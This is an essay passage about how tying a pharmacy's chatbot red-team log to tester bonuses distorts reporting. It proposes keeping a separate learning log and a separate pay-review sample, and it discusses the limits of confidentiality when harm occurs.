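The pharmacy might use its red team's log both to learn how the chatbot fails and to decide the testers' bonuses. Once bonuses depend on the log, a tester has a reason to list each variant separately and to leave out searches that found nothing. The pharmacy then loses information about which attacks don't work and how long it took to find the ones that do.

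Punishing people based on a count can have the same effect. Wei and Heim's point about candour applies inside a company as well as to regulators. A pharmacist who might lose a bonus for reporting a wrong dose has less reason to describe her own mistake, even if doing so would help others avoid it.

One solution is to keep two records. The first would be a full log of attacks, near misses, doubtful cases and dead ends, for the people who improve the chatbot. They could share patterns and monthly totals with managers, but not individual testers' counts. The second would be a small random sample of finished work, reviewed for quality, which managers could use to decide pay.

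Maintaining two records costs more, and separating them protects learning only if staff trust the separation. If a manager searched the log even once for a reason to dismiss someone, staff could lose trust that took years to build. The pharmacy would therefore need to control access to the log, not just promise that managers won't look.

Confidentiality also cannot cover everything. If a customer takes a wrong dose and goes to hospital, the pharmacy should still make any report the law requires, and investigators should be able to obtain the chatbot's records. A pharmacist's confidential account of her mistake can help the company learn, but it need not be the only evidence of the harm. The pharmacy should also be able to punish a tester who invents a finding, because that too makes the learning record less reliable.
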